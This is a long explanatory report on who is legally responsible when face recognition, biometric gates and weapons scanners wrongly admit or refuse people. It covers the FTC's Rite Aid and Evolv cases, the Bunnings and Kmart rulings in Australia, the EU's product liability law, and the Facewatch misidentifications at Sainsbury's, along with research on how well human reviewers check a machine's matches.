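According to the complaint, Rite Aid never tested the software's accuracy before using it, or asked its first vendor whether anyone else had. It had rules on picture quality but regularly broke them. It did not check that employees had completed their one or two hours of training, which barely mentioned false alerts. Employees were supposed to record what happened after each alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they did not do so for about two thirds of alerts. The alerts generally did not show the similarity score, so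 an employee could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

Some of the errors would have been obvious to anyone who compared the pictures. In one case, employees called the police and told a Black woman to leave after the system matched her with a picture that they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC alleged that Black, Asian, Latino and female customers were especially likely to be harmed in this way. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group.

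Rite Aid settled, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned it from using face recognition in its shops for five years, "whether directly or through an intermediary". The company therefore could not hire someone else to use the technology for it. Rite Aid also had to delete the pictures and any algorithms derived from them, and tell other companies that had received them to do the same. The FTC says that if Rite Aid uses another biometric security system, it must notify people when it acts against them because of the system's output, and answer their complaints in writing.

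No court tested the allegations, and Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied them in the settlement. It said publicly that it fundamentally disagreed with them and had run only a pilot in a limited number of shops, ending it more than three years earlier, according to Alder in the *HIPAA Journal*. The order is good evidence of what the FTC expects from an operator, but weaker evidence of what a judge would have decided after a contested trial.

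### Bunnings, Kmart and Madison Square Garden

The Australian hardware chain Bunnings contested a privacy ruling on its use of face recognition and won part of the case. It used the technology in 62 shops between 2018 and 2021, according to *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*, from the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC. Hitachi supplied the technology, as iTnews' *Bunnings facial recognition privacy breach ruling partially reversed* reports. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner found that Bunnings had broken the Privacy Act. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists the main reasons. Customers had not consented, and unclear or missing signs left them unaware of the scanning. Bunnings also lacked relevant staff training and a clear policy on the information it held.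 The Commissioner also thought scanning thousands of people went further than reasonably necessary to deal with crime.

Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the decision. According to *Facial recognition technology on trial*, a summary by the law firm Gadens, the tribunal ruled on 4 February 2026 that the company had been allowed to collect facial data without consent because it had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft in its shops. But the tribunal agreed with the Commissioner that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the scanning. It also found that the company should have done a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, the OAIC reports.

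Hitachi could not have done either of these things on its own. The signs had to go up at Bunnings' doors, and only Bunnings knew how often customers had threatened its staff and whether extra guards or better lighting might have been enough. A vendor can provide a template for a risk assessment but cannot know whether a particular shop has a good enough reason to scan everyone who walks in.

The Commissioner had ruled against another retailer, Kmart Australia, in September 2025. Kmart had scanned everyone who entered 28 of its shops between June 2020 and July 2022 to catch refund fraud, without telling customers or asking for their consent. It relied on an exception for tackling unlawful activity, but the Commissioner found the scanning disproportionate because it affected many thousands of people who weren't suspected of anything. The tribunal's later ruling on Bunnings was more permissive,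 but Kmart's case looks harder to defend, because refund fraud is less serious than violence and a shop can check for it at the returns desk.

An operator that writes a rule banning certain people cannot pass responsibility for that rule to anyone else. In 2022, the company that runs Madison Square Garden used face recognition at its New York venues to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it. One of them had come to Radio City Music Hall with her daughter's Girl Scout troop. The system identified her correctly, and the guards followed the company's policy. Managers had decided to ban these lawyers, so a more accurate algorithm or a more careful guard would not have prevented the disputed refusals.

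### "We cannot see inside the software"

Operators have a better argument when the software does make a mistake. A supermarket cannot inspect the vendor's model because the vendor keeps it secret, and even an engineer with full access could not easily tell why the model confused two faces. On this view, the supermarket sensibly relied on experts, and blaming it for a false match is like blaming a passenger for a fault in the aircraft. BNSF similarly argued at trial that it had reasonably relied on an industry expert and could not control the technology, according to Mondaq's *Are BIPA Claims a Runaway Train*.

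An operator can notice that a model's results are bad without understanding how it works. Between December 2019 and July 2020, Rite Aid's system produced more than 2,000 alerts in which the same person on its list seemed to be in distant places within an impossibly or implausibly short time. Anyone with a list of the alerts and a map could have spotted this. The operator also chooses the threshold for an alert, who goes on the list and what the guards do after an alert. It can raise the threshold or tell the guards to stop approaching people while it investigates.

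The vendor may also have warned the operator that the system could be wrong, which makes it hard for the operator to claim that it trusted the vendor's expertise. According to the FTC, Rite Aid's contract with its first vendor expressly disclaimed any warranty that the face recognition was accurate or reliable, and any responsibility for misidentification. The second vendor's alerts described a match as only "probable" and advised employees to use discretion.

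The argument has more force where the operator cannot see the errors. If the vendor's promised rate of one false match per million comparisons meant five false alerts a day, the imaginary shop in the earlier example would soon notice fifty. The operator of a staff door that checks each face against a single card record would be less likely to notice a higher error rate, because almost everyone who uses the door is the right person. A false match happens only when a stranger tries someone else's card, and a stranger who gets in this way does not report the error.

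To test the same promise at that door, the operator would have to have the wrong people try to enter about 3 million times, with no false matches. A statistical rule of thumb is that if no errors occur in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is one in a million. No employer can run that many trials with its own staff, so it has to rely on the vendor's figures or on a laboratory such as NIST. Small shops have a similar problem when they check for differences between groups. A shop that gets one alert every three days has only about 120 a year, and perhaps 20 of these concern customers from a particular minority. If five of the 20 were wrong, the cause could be bias in the software or chance.

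A fair standard for an operator therefore depends on what it could have found out. Any operator can ask for independent test results before buying, count its false alerts and act on complaints. A retailer with hundreds of shops can also combine their figures and look for differences between groups, which a corner shop cannot do. If the vendor hid a defect that no reasonable check would have revealed, the operator has a strong case for making the vendor pay, possibly under product liability law. The operator would still owe the person it turned away an explanation, and it could prevent a repeat the next day by switching the system off.

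## When does the vendor have to answer?

A vendor may have to answer both to the operator that bought its system and to the people the system admits or turns away. The operator can complain if the vendor breaks their contract. Someone turned away at the gate usually has no contract with the vendor, so they need another law that gives them a claim. Product liability law can help if they were injured, and privacy law can help if the vendor collected their face or fingerprint data without permission. Laws against misleading advertising mainly protect buyers. A person who lost only an afternoon to a wrongful refusal can rarely claim anything from the vendor.

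### Europe's new law on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they took all reasonable care. Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs inside a camera or as a cloud service. Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product, as Januschewsky explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The directive also treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, including an operator that builds its own.

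The EU's new product liability directive applies to products supplied after 8 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The published text said 9 December but was later corrected. A face reader supplied on 9 December falls under the new rules, while one supplied in November stays under the old ones. A large software update could bring the older reader under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied on the day of the change.

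Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and several are late. Germany published its new law on 27 October, but Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, though the older product law still applies.

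### What can a person wrongly turned away recover?

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of private data and damage to property, except property the owner uses only for work. Pure economic loss (losing money without injury or damage), invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create a claim by themselves. The table applies these rules to imaginary cases.

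| What happened | Claim against the vendor under the directive |
|---|---|
| A shop asks a customer to leave after a false match | No, since embarrassment alone does not count as damage |
| A staff door rejects a temporary worker, who loses a day's pay | No, this is pure economic loss |
| A false match leads to a public accusation, and the customer develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder | Possibly, if a defect caused the disorder |
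| A door rejects a resident on a freezing night, and the resident gets frostbite | Probably, if the door was defective |
| A faulty barrier comes down on a visitor's private car | Yes |
| The same barrier hits a van used only for deliveries | No |

Even an injured person has to show that the product was defective, which means that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Poor performance alone isn't enough. A vendor could argue that a reader that rejects one employee in a hundred is annoying but not dangerous. Every face recognition system makes some mistakes, so a single false match doesn't prove a defect. The claim is stronger if the danger was easy to foresee. For example, the directive's preamble says that a product that relies on the internet and becomes unsafe when the connection fails could be defective. A gate that traps people inside a burning building because it cannot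 reach its server might well be defective for that reason.

When a court judges whether a product meant to prevent harm is defective, it must consider whether the product failed to prevent that harm. The directive's preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, but a weapons scanner also fits. If a scanner misses a knife and someone uses it to stab a visitor, the visitor may have a claim against the manufacturer, which cannot reduce its share by blaming the attacker or a careless guard. The directive therefore does much more for the victims of someone wrongly admitted than for people wrongly refused. A vendor thinking only about this law would prefer a scanner that stops ten harmless visitors to one that misses an attacker.

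The rules on evidence help claimants. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. In cases of great technical complexity, a claimant may only need to show that a defect was likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

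A customer who wants to know why a system mistook her for a thief could use this kind of help, but she can get it only if she suffered one of the listed types of damage. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew, might have filled part of the gap. It covered fault-based claims under national law, which can include discrimination claims. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the provider's fault caused the harm. It would have made existing claims easier to prove without creating a new right to compensation.

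The European Commission listed its proposed AI liability directive for withdrawal in February 2025 and published the formal notice that October, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports. It thought governments were unlikely to agree. A European Parliament committee had also considered the law premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

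Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right said the EU's AI Act was enough, as Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI with a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The new product law already covers something like this, but it leaves out people whom a machine accused or excluded without injuring them.

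### American product law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts developed it for physical goods. A door controller or a scanner is plainly a product, and a court will usually treat the software inside it as part of the machine. Software sold by itself is harder to classify. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind a risk score that New Jersey used in pretrial release decisions, after a man released under that system allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was neither tangible nor commercially distributed.

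Some courts have since been more willing to apply product law to software. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling in one case, but it suggests how someone might sue over a dangerously designed cloud-based access system.

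American product liability law generally does not compensate uninjured people for purely financial losses, and the temporary worker who lost a day's pay would probably get nothing from the vendor in either Chicago or Berlin.

### The scanner that was supposed to find every weapon

A vendor can also face legal action over what it says about its product. Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells scanners for the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. People walk through without emptying their pockets while the scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects, as Ferguson explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). More than 800 schools in 40 American states had the scanners by the time the FTC sued Evolv in November 2024.

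The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely told customers its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. Evolv had also claimed that the scanners were more accurate than metal detectors and would cut labour costs by 70%. But they reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone brought into a school in October 2022 and used to stab a student. They also raised alarms over laptops, binders and water bottles.

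After the stabbing, school officials made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half the students set off an alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to check 500 of them every morning. Evolv released its own more sensitive setting in 2023, but said it would still miss some knives, would cause more false alarms and might require extra staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. The FTC observed that this made the system more like an ordinary, cheaper metal detector.

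The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) asked the court to approve a settlement that Evolv had already agreed to. Evolv had to offer certain schools the chance to cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, which mattered because its contracts generally tied customers in for several years. The order also barred Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, speed, false alarms, labour costs or test results. Cera and Koppelman report in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that Evolv paid no fine and admitted no guilt, and that one customer hoped to buy more scanners.

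The settlement gave nothing to the stabbed student or to students searched because of a water bottle, and individuals cannot sue under the federal law the FTC used. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that stopping deception also protects the children who rely on such equipment. This is true, but stopping deception protects them only from future harm.

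The schools could have tested some of the claims themselves. If a scanner misses one knife in ten, carrying a knife through it 20 times gives an 88% chance of at least one miss. Other claims are harder for a buyer to test. In December 2024 the FTC took action against IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, for saying that its product had no racial or gender bias. IntelliVision also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces. According to the agency, it had used pictures of only about 100,000 people and generated variants of them, which a corner shop could not have discovered.

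### Vendors that keep the data

A vendor that collects or stores people's facial or fingerprint data has its own duties under the Illinois law used against BNSF. Employees sued Kronos, which supplied fingerprint time clocks to their employers, alleging that it had obtained their data without the required consent. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2020, and Kronos later settled for $15.3 million. But in 2021, another judge in Illinois dismissed a shopper's claim against Hanwha, whose cameras a T.J. Maxx store used, because the shopper had not adequately alleged that Hanwha itself collected or possessed the facial data.

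A vendor can also fail to protect the data it stores. In 2021, hackers broke into the systems of Verkada, a security camera company, and gained access to more than 150,000 of its customers' cameras. The FTC alleged in 2024 that Verkada's security had been inadequate, and a settlement required the company to improve it. Customers could not have prevented the break-in by training their guards better. Similarly, Facewatch, which runs a watchlist shared by shops, cannot leave responsibility for that data to the shops.

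These duties don't depend on whether the gate made the right decision. An employee may have a claim even if a fingerprint reader correctly admits them every day, and someone who signed a proper consent form may have no claim even if the reader wrongly rejects them.

### What the contract leaves to the operator

When a system fails, the operator usually looks first at its contract with the vendor. The contract may limit the vendor's liability to what the operator paid in the previous year, and exclude indirect losses such as lost business. Suppose a supermarket pays £20,000 a year for face recognition, and a defect in the software leads to £150,000 in compensation and legal costs. Under this cap, the supermarket can recover at most £20,000, even if the vendor was entirely to blame.

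A vendor can also disclaim particular promises. Rite Aid's first vendor, for example, disclaimed any promise of accuracy. A clause that makes the customer responsible for setting the threshold has a similar effect. If the customer complains of too many false alerts, the vendor can reply that the customer should have set the threshold higher. Some contracts go further and require the customer to reimburse the vendor if a third party sues the vendor.

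The law limits some of these clauses. In the United Kingdom, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and a court can strike out many other exclusions in standard terms if they are unreasonable. Under the European Union directive, no contract can reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person. If a manufacturer builds a small company's software into a gate, the two can agree that the manufacturer will not seek repayment from the software company, but the injured person can still claim in full from either.

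A liability cap does not bind the person at the gate either, so that person may win a claim against the operator, which can then pass very little of the cost on to the vendor.

A cap on a vendor's liability can be fair. A vendor that earns £20,000 a year from a shop cannot sensibly accept unlimited liability for what the shop's guards might do, and an insurer would charge a lot to cover it. But the same cap can protect a vendor that knew its software was bad at telling certain customers apart. A buyer with hundreds of shops may be able to negotiate an exception for such cases, while a corner shop generally has to accept the standard terms.

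### Protection after a terrorist attack

American vendors of security equipment can also get legal protection under the SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002 so that fear of lawsuits would not stop companies from selling technology that could save lives from terrorism, as SecurityInformed explains. A vendor applies to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which can approve the product at either of two levels, according to DHS's *Approved Technologies*. Designation limits the vendor's liability to the amount of insurance that DHS requires it to carry, and rules out punitive damages. Certification adds a presumption that the vendor has a complete defence, which claimants can overcome only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the vendor's application.

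Evolv's walk-through scanner, Express, has a SAFETY Act designation, and its bag scanner, eXpedite, received one in June 2026, according to Evolv Technology's *Evolv eXpedite™ Achieves SAFETY Act Designation* (2026). An earlier scanner, Edge, also had one. An operator can also apply for its own site. The DHS list includes the entire security programme, both equipment and procedures, of the Toyota Center, an arena in Houston.

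The protection covers only claims arising from an act of terrorism, and the Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether an attack qualifies. It would probably not apply to an ordinary school stabbing, and it does not cover a claim by a visitor whom a scanner wrongly stops. Approval also does not mean that a scanner finds every weapon. Evolv Technology said that designated products had undergone "rigorous use and review", but the FTC objected to what the company told schools.

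The Act may also shield operators, because it directs lawsuits towards the seller of the approved technology. The hotel company MGM tried to use it after a gunman in one of its hotels fired on a concert in Las Vegas in 2017. DHS had certified the concert security contractor's services, and in 2018 MGM asked federal courts to declare that victims therefore could not sue it. The Secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM later settled for up to $800 million, so the courts never ruled on its argument.

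### "We only supplied the software"

A vendor can fairly argue that it controls neither the site nor the staff. It did not see the evidence for the shop's ban, choose the guards or tell them to confront a customer in front of a queue. A hospital may be using the same software without trouble. If vendors had to pay for everything guards did after an alert, careful operators would pay higher prices to cover careless ones, and careless operators would have less reason to train their staff. The argument is especially good for a vendor that sells a program to run on the operator's own computers and has no further access to it.

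Many vendors keep more control than this. Suppose a vendor installs a new matching algorithm that gives slightly higher similarity scores. The shop has left its threshold at 93%, but it now gets more false alerts. Under the European Union directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect was caused by an update under its control, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

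The argument is weaker still if the vendor hosts the service, because the vendor may then be helping to make the decision. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. The applicant alleged that the employers had delegated part of the hiring decision to Workday, so it could be liable as their agent. The case concerns jobs, and the ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but a lawyer could make a similar argument about a vendor that checks faces and sends back an instruction to refuse entry.

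A vendor that hosts alerts from hundreds of shops can see patterns that a single shop can't. With 20,000 alerts about minority shoppers, it can probably tell bias from chance, provided the shops record which alerts were wrong and there is a lawful way to compare groups. It can then retrain the software, raise the default threshold or prevent shops from setting a very low one. If the vendor sends out a correction and a shop never installs it, the shop has to answer for the errors that follow.

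## Does a human check work, and should the person who checks take the blame?

On 27 January 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London took Warren Rajah's shopping from him and told him to leave. Facewatch's face recognition system had sent an alert about another man in the shop, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error*. Pavlyuk reports in *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender* that one employee looked from her phone to Rajah's face and nodded to her colleagues.

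Sainsbury's and Facewatch both blamed human error. Facewatch told Rajah it had played no part in staff approaching him, but he had to send it a photograph and a copy of his passport to learn that he was not on its list. Sainsbury's apologised, offered him a £75 voucher and promised the shop's managers more training.

Sainsbury's tells customers that trained colleagues review every alert before anyone acts on it. In this case, the human check that was supposed to catch the machine's mistakes introduced a mistake itself.

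### What went wrong in the shops

In August, two managers at a Sainsbury's in East Dulwich refused to serve Matt Arnold while he waited at a self-service checkout for someone to approve an alcohol purchase. They cited an incident "earlier in the week", according to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*. Arnold had already scanned his shopping and his loyalty card, which a shoplifter would have little reason to do. Facewatch, the shop's facial recognition supplier, said it had sent a correct alert and the retailer had mishandled it. Sainsbury's agreed that the error was human, but neither company made clear what the managers had got wrong. Facewatch suspended its alerts to the shop, and Arnold received a £150 voucher, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*.

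The case did not change the company's plans. Sainsbury's already had the system in 55 shops in July and intended to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). Two weeks after staff ejected Arnold, it was still going ahead, Neerman (2026) reported in *Sainsbury’s sticks with facial recognition despite “false shoplifter” controversy*.

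In other cases, an employee could have compared the faces correctly and still thrown out an innocent person. In April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long, who was 66, that he had stolen goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. He had bought cat treats for £7. The system recognised him correctly, but somebody had wrongly reported him as a thief. Security footage cleared him, and B&M staff told him the footage had been due to be deleted in three days, according to Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition*.

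A wrong entry in the system can also get someone turned away from another shop. Staff at a Home Bargains in Salford ordered Danielle Horan to leave in May 2025 after the system identified her as a toilet roll thief. More than a week later, staff at a different branch refused to let her in, as Saatchi and Quinn reported for the BBC.

Nobody knows how common such cases are. In *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (May 2026), the campaign group Big Brother Watch said it had been in contact with 21 wrongly flagged people over the previous year. Many others may never have contacted a campaign group. The same note describes a former security guard's allegation that shops had listed innocent people for "malicious reasons".

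### How someone gets on Facewatch's list

A shop employee reports an incident and uploads a picture. According to Facewatch's privacy notice, the report must include a witness statement and reasonable grounds to suspect the person, and Facewatch reviews every report for both. The person does not have to have been charged or convicted. An entry normally lasts for a year after the person's last recorded incident, or two years if it involved a weapon, an injury or a threat of either. In 2022, shops up to 8 miles away in London, or 46 miles away in the countryside, could receive alerts about the person, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch counters Big Brother Watch's biometric surveillance claims, plans expansion*.

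The false report about Long got onto the list anyway. Someone at Facewatch who sees a plausible statement and a clear picture cannot tell that the man paid without also watching the till footage. When Long complained, Facewatch replied that the shop's users must confirm that their reports are accurate, and that it had suspended the user responsible, according to Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*.

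Facewatch says it is the data controller for its list and alerts, but tells shops that they are data controllers when they enter and use data. Under that division, B&M was accountable for the false report about Long and for what its staff did after the alert, while Facewatch was accountable for storing the report and sending the alert.

### What "99.98% accurate" leaves out

Sainsbury's responded to Arnold's complaint by assuring customers that the system is 99.98% accurate. Facewatch has also advertised 99.87% "in live conditions" and once gave 99.97% for its algorithms and human analysts combined. According to SecurityBrief UK, the current figure describes accuracy after two algorithms and a human verification stage, before an alert reaches the shop. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) points out that Facewatch judges for itself which matches were correct.

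The 99.98% figure could mean two things. Facewatch sent 516,739 alerts in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch FRT records twice as many UK retail alerts in 2025*. If 99.98% of those alerts showed the right person, about 100 were wrong. But if 99.98% is the share of all shoppers whom the system classifies correctly, a shop with 10,000 customers a day could wrongly flag two of them daily. In that case the figure would not be impressive. Dix (2026), in *Facial recognition*, estimates that shoplifting happens on about one shop visit in 10,000, so a system that never sent alerts would be 99.99% accurate.

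The cases of Rajah, Arnold and Long do not count as errors in the 99.98% figure on either reading. There was no alert about Rajah, Facewatch considers the alert in Arnold's case correct, and Long was the man pictured on the list.

The figure also leaves out listed people whom the cameras miss. To count them, someone has to know who walked past. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises forces to put known people, such as their own staff, on a test list and count how often the system detects them. A retailer could do the same. It could also measure how well its employees check the alerts, but tests of the whole system, including the people who work with it, are rare, according to evidence submitted to the UK Parliament.

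It is unclear how many people check a typical alert. Facewatch states in one part of its privacy notice that a trained employee checks all alerts. In another part, it states that an alert goes out if either the similarity is at least 99% or an analyst considers it a match. Asian Trader similarly reports that analysts step in when a match requires human intervention. The shop assistant may therefore be the first person to look at some alerts.

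Facewatch is also preparing to alert the police directly, in about four seconds, when certain listed people enter a shop, according to *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026). That is hardly enough time for an employee to find the customer, let alone compare the faces.

### What the regulator found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told Facewatch in February 2022 that the company had breached eight provisions of data protection law, including those on fairness, data retention and the protection of children. The ICO accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate aim, but found that Facewatch had failed to balance it against people's rights. The ICO closed the case in March 2023 without taking action, because Facewatch had made or promised improvements. It blacked out the improvements in the published letter, so outsiders cannot tell whether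 any concerned the human checks.

Facewatch then advertised that the ICO had found it "fully compliant" with the law. In May 2023 the ICO called this misleading, because it had looked at only certain aspects of the service at one point in time. Facewatch apologised and removed the claim.

The ICO had also warned that it would look again if it heard of further incidents. By February 2026 it was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch about Long, according to Shipton. In late November, SmarterArticles still described the ICO's record on Facewatch as eight breaches and no enforcement.

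### How well people compare faces

Most people are not good at comparing strangers' faces, although they recognise their friends easily and assume they can do both. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In a further test they did no better than students, and officers with more experience were no more accurate, though some individuals were very good. According to a summary published by the World Economic Forum (2016), "you've either got it or you haven't", and training makes little difference.

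Comparing faces is harder when software has chosen them, because the software picks people who look alike. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues gave people a photograph and a list of similar faces that an algorithm had found in a passport database. The participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day again did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. Training can therefore help, but these examiners had far more of it than a shop assistant is likely to get.

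Even a mediocre check is worth having. Suppose a shop gets five false alerts a day, or 35 a week. If its staff accepted 14% of them, as the passport officers did, they would approach about five innocent customers a week. If they accepted half, they would approach 17 or 18. A second, equally accurate employee who judged independently could reduce the five to fewer than one a week. But two employees looking at the same blurred picture will often make the same mistake, and a second employee who trusts the first adds nothing.

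Facewatch has recruited "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, as analysts. This fits the research, which suggests that choosing the right people matters more than giving staff a short training course. But the shop makes the final check, and usually leaves it to whoever is on duty.

### When the machine's advice helps

Combining independent judgements gives the best results. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips and colleagues, 2018) tested 184 people, including 57 forensic examiners, on 20 difficult pairs of faces. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. The examiners had up to three months and gave their answers without seeing the algorithm's.

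A shop assistant sees the machine's answer before judging a match, an arrangement that Carragher and Hancock (2023) tested in *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*. In five experiments, participants judged pairs of faces after seeing the decision of a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. The advice made them more accurate than they had been alone, but still less accurate than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that most people found easy. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock found the same in 2024 with 160 participants and a system that was 95% accurate, although a few participants made no mistakes with its help.

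Adding a person does not automatically make a system more accurate, but these results don't show that shops should drop the check. An error by the software and an error by an employee may do different amounts of harm, and an employee can notice things a photograph doesn't show, such as a customer paying for a trolley full of shopping.

### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments in which participants compared pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or different people. Most of the labels were correct, and participants made more errors when a label was wrong.

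*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) looked at why this happens. In the study, 376 volunteers rated how likely it was that two pictures showed the same person. Some saw an earlier decision, which they were told came from a computer or a human, and others saw none. Seeing a decision shifted ratings by a full step on the scale, but volunteers who saw one were just as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones as those who saw none. They had examined the faces properly and then needed less evidence to agree with the earlier decision. The effect was the same whether they thought a computer or a human had made that decision, although they said they trusted humans less.

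This weakens the idea that a reviewer who accepts a false alert must have been careless. Telling staff to look harder may not help much if they are already looking. It might help more to have them compare the pictures before they see the score, or to tell them how often past alerts were wrong. Facewatch's alerts show a certainty percentage, the type of offence and any warning about violence, all of which could influence employees before they have studied the face.

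Rare errors are particularly hard to catch. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, compared tests where half the pairs showed different people with tests where only 10% did. Participants missed a larger share of the mismatches in the 10% tests, even when they could correct their answers or look again.

If Facewatch is right that only one alert in 5,000 shows the wrong person, a shop that gets 20 alerts a month would see a false match about once every 21 years. Its employees would learn from experience that the system is always right, and would probably believe it when it was wrong. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the images that baggage screeners see. A retailer could send staff occasional test alerts with the wrong face, and tell them afterwards whether they had caught the mistake.

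Most of the experiments took place at computers, where participants faced no physical danger. There is less evidence from the street. An independent review of the London Metropolitan Police's face recognition trials could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*. In the review, which Fussey and Murray published in 2019, officers dismissed 16 matches as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. The officers' check probably spared some innocent people a stop, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the wrong person. The software has improved a lot since then, but it is less clear that officers have become better at checking its matches.

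None of these experiments covers the mistake that led to Rajah's ejection. An employee has to decide whether the camera picture shows the listed person, and then work out which customer is the one in the picture. Sainsbury's staff failed at the second task, and better matching software would not have helped them.

### Why blame lands on the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human in an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control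 room led the staff to believe it was shut, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Investigators and the press still put much of the blame on the staff.

"Liability sink" is a similar idea with more emphasis on legal consequences. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) use the term for a person who takes the blame for a machine's outputs that they were not responsible for creating and may not understand well enough. They note that someone can be liable without being at fault, so a supermarket can compensate a customer without first finding an employee to punish.

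The shop cases partly fit this pattern. After each one, the companies told the public that the technology had worked and a person had failed. This account helps Facewatch by protecting the product it sells. It helps Sainsbury's much less, because an employer is normally liable for mistakes its staff make at work, so when Sainsbury's says that its own managers approached the wrong man, it is admitting responsibility.

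But Elish's argument concerns people with limited control, and the employees at Elephant and Castle had quite a lot. They could have looked again, asked Rajah his name or let him finish shopping. It would be odd to excuse them completely just because a machine sent the alert.

### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

If reviewers never had to answer for their decisions, some would stop checking. Customers who are thrown out also have good reason to want a person to take responsibility, rather than have the company blame its procedures. Pharmacists answer for the pills they hand over even though a doctor wrote the prescription and a computer printed the label. On this view, a trained reviewer with enough time, the right information and the power to refuse can fairly take the blame for a mistake.

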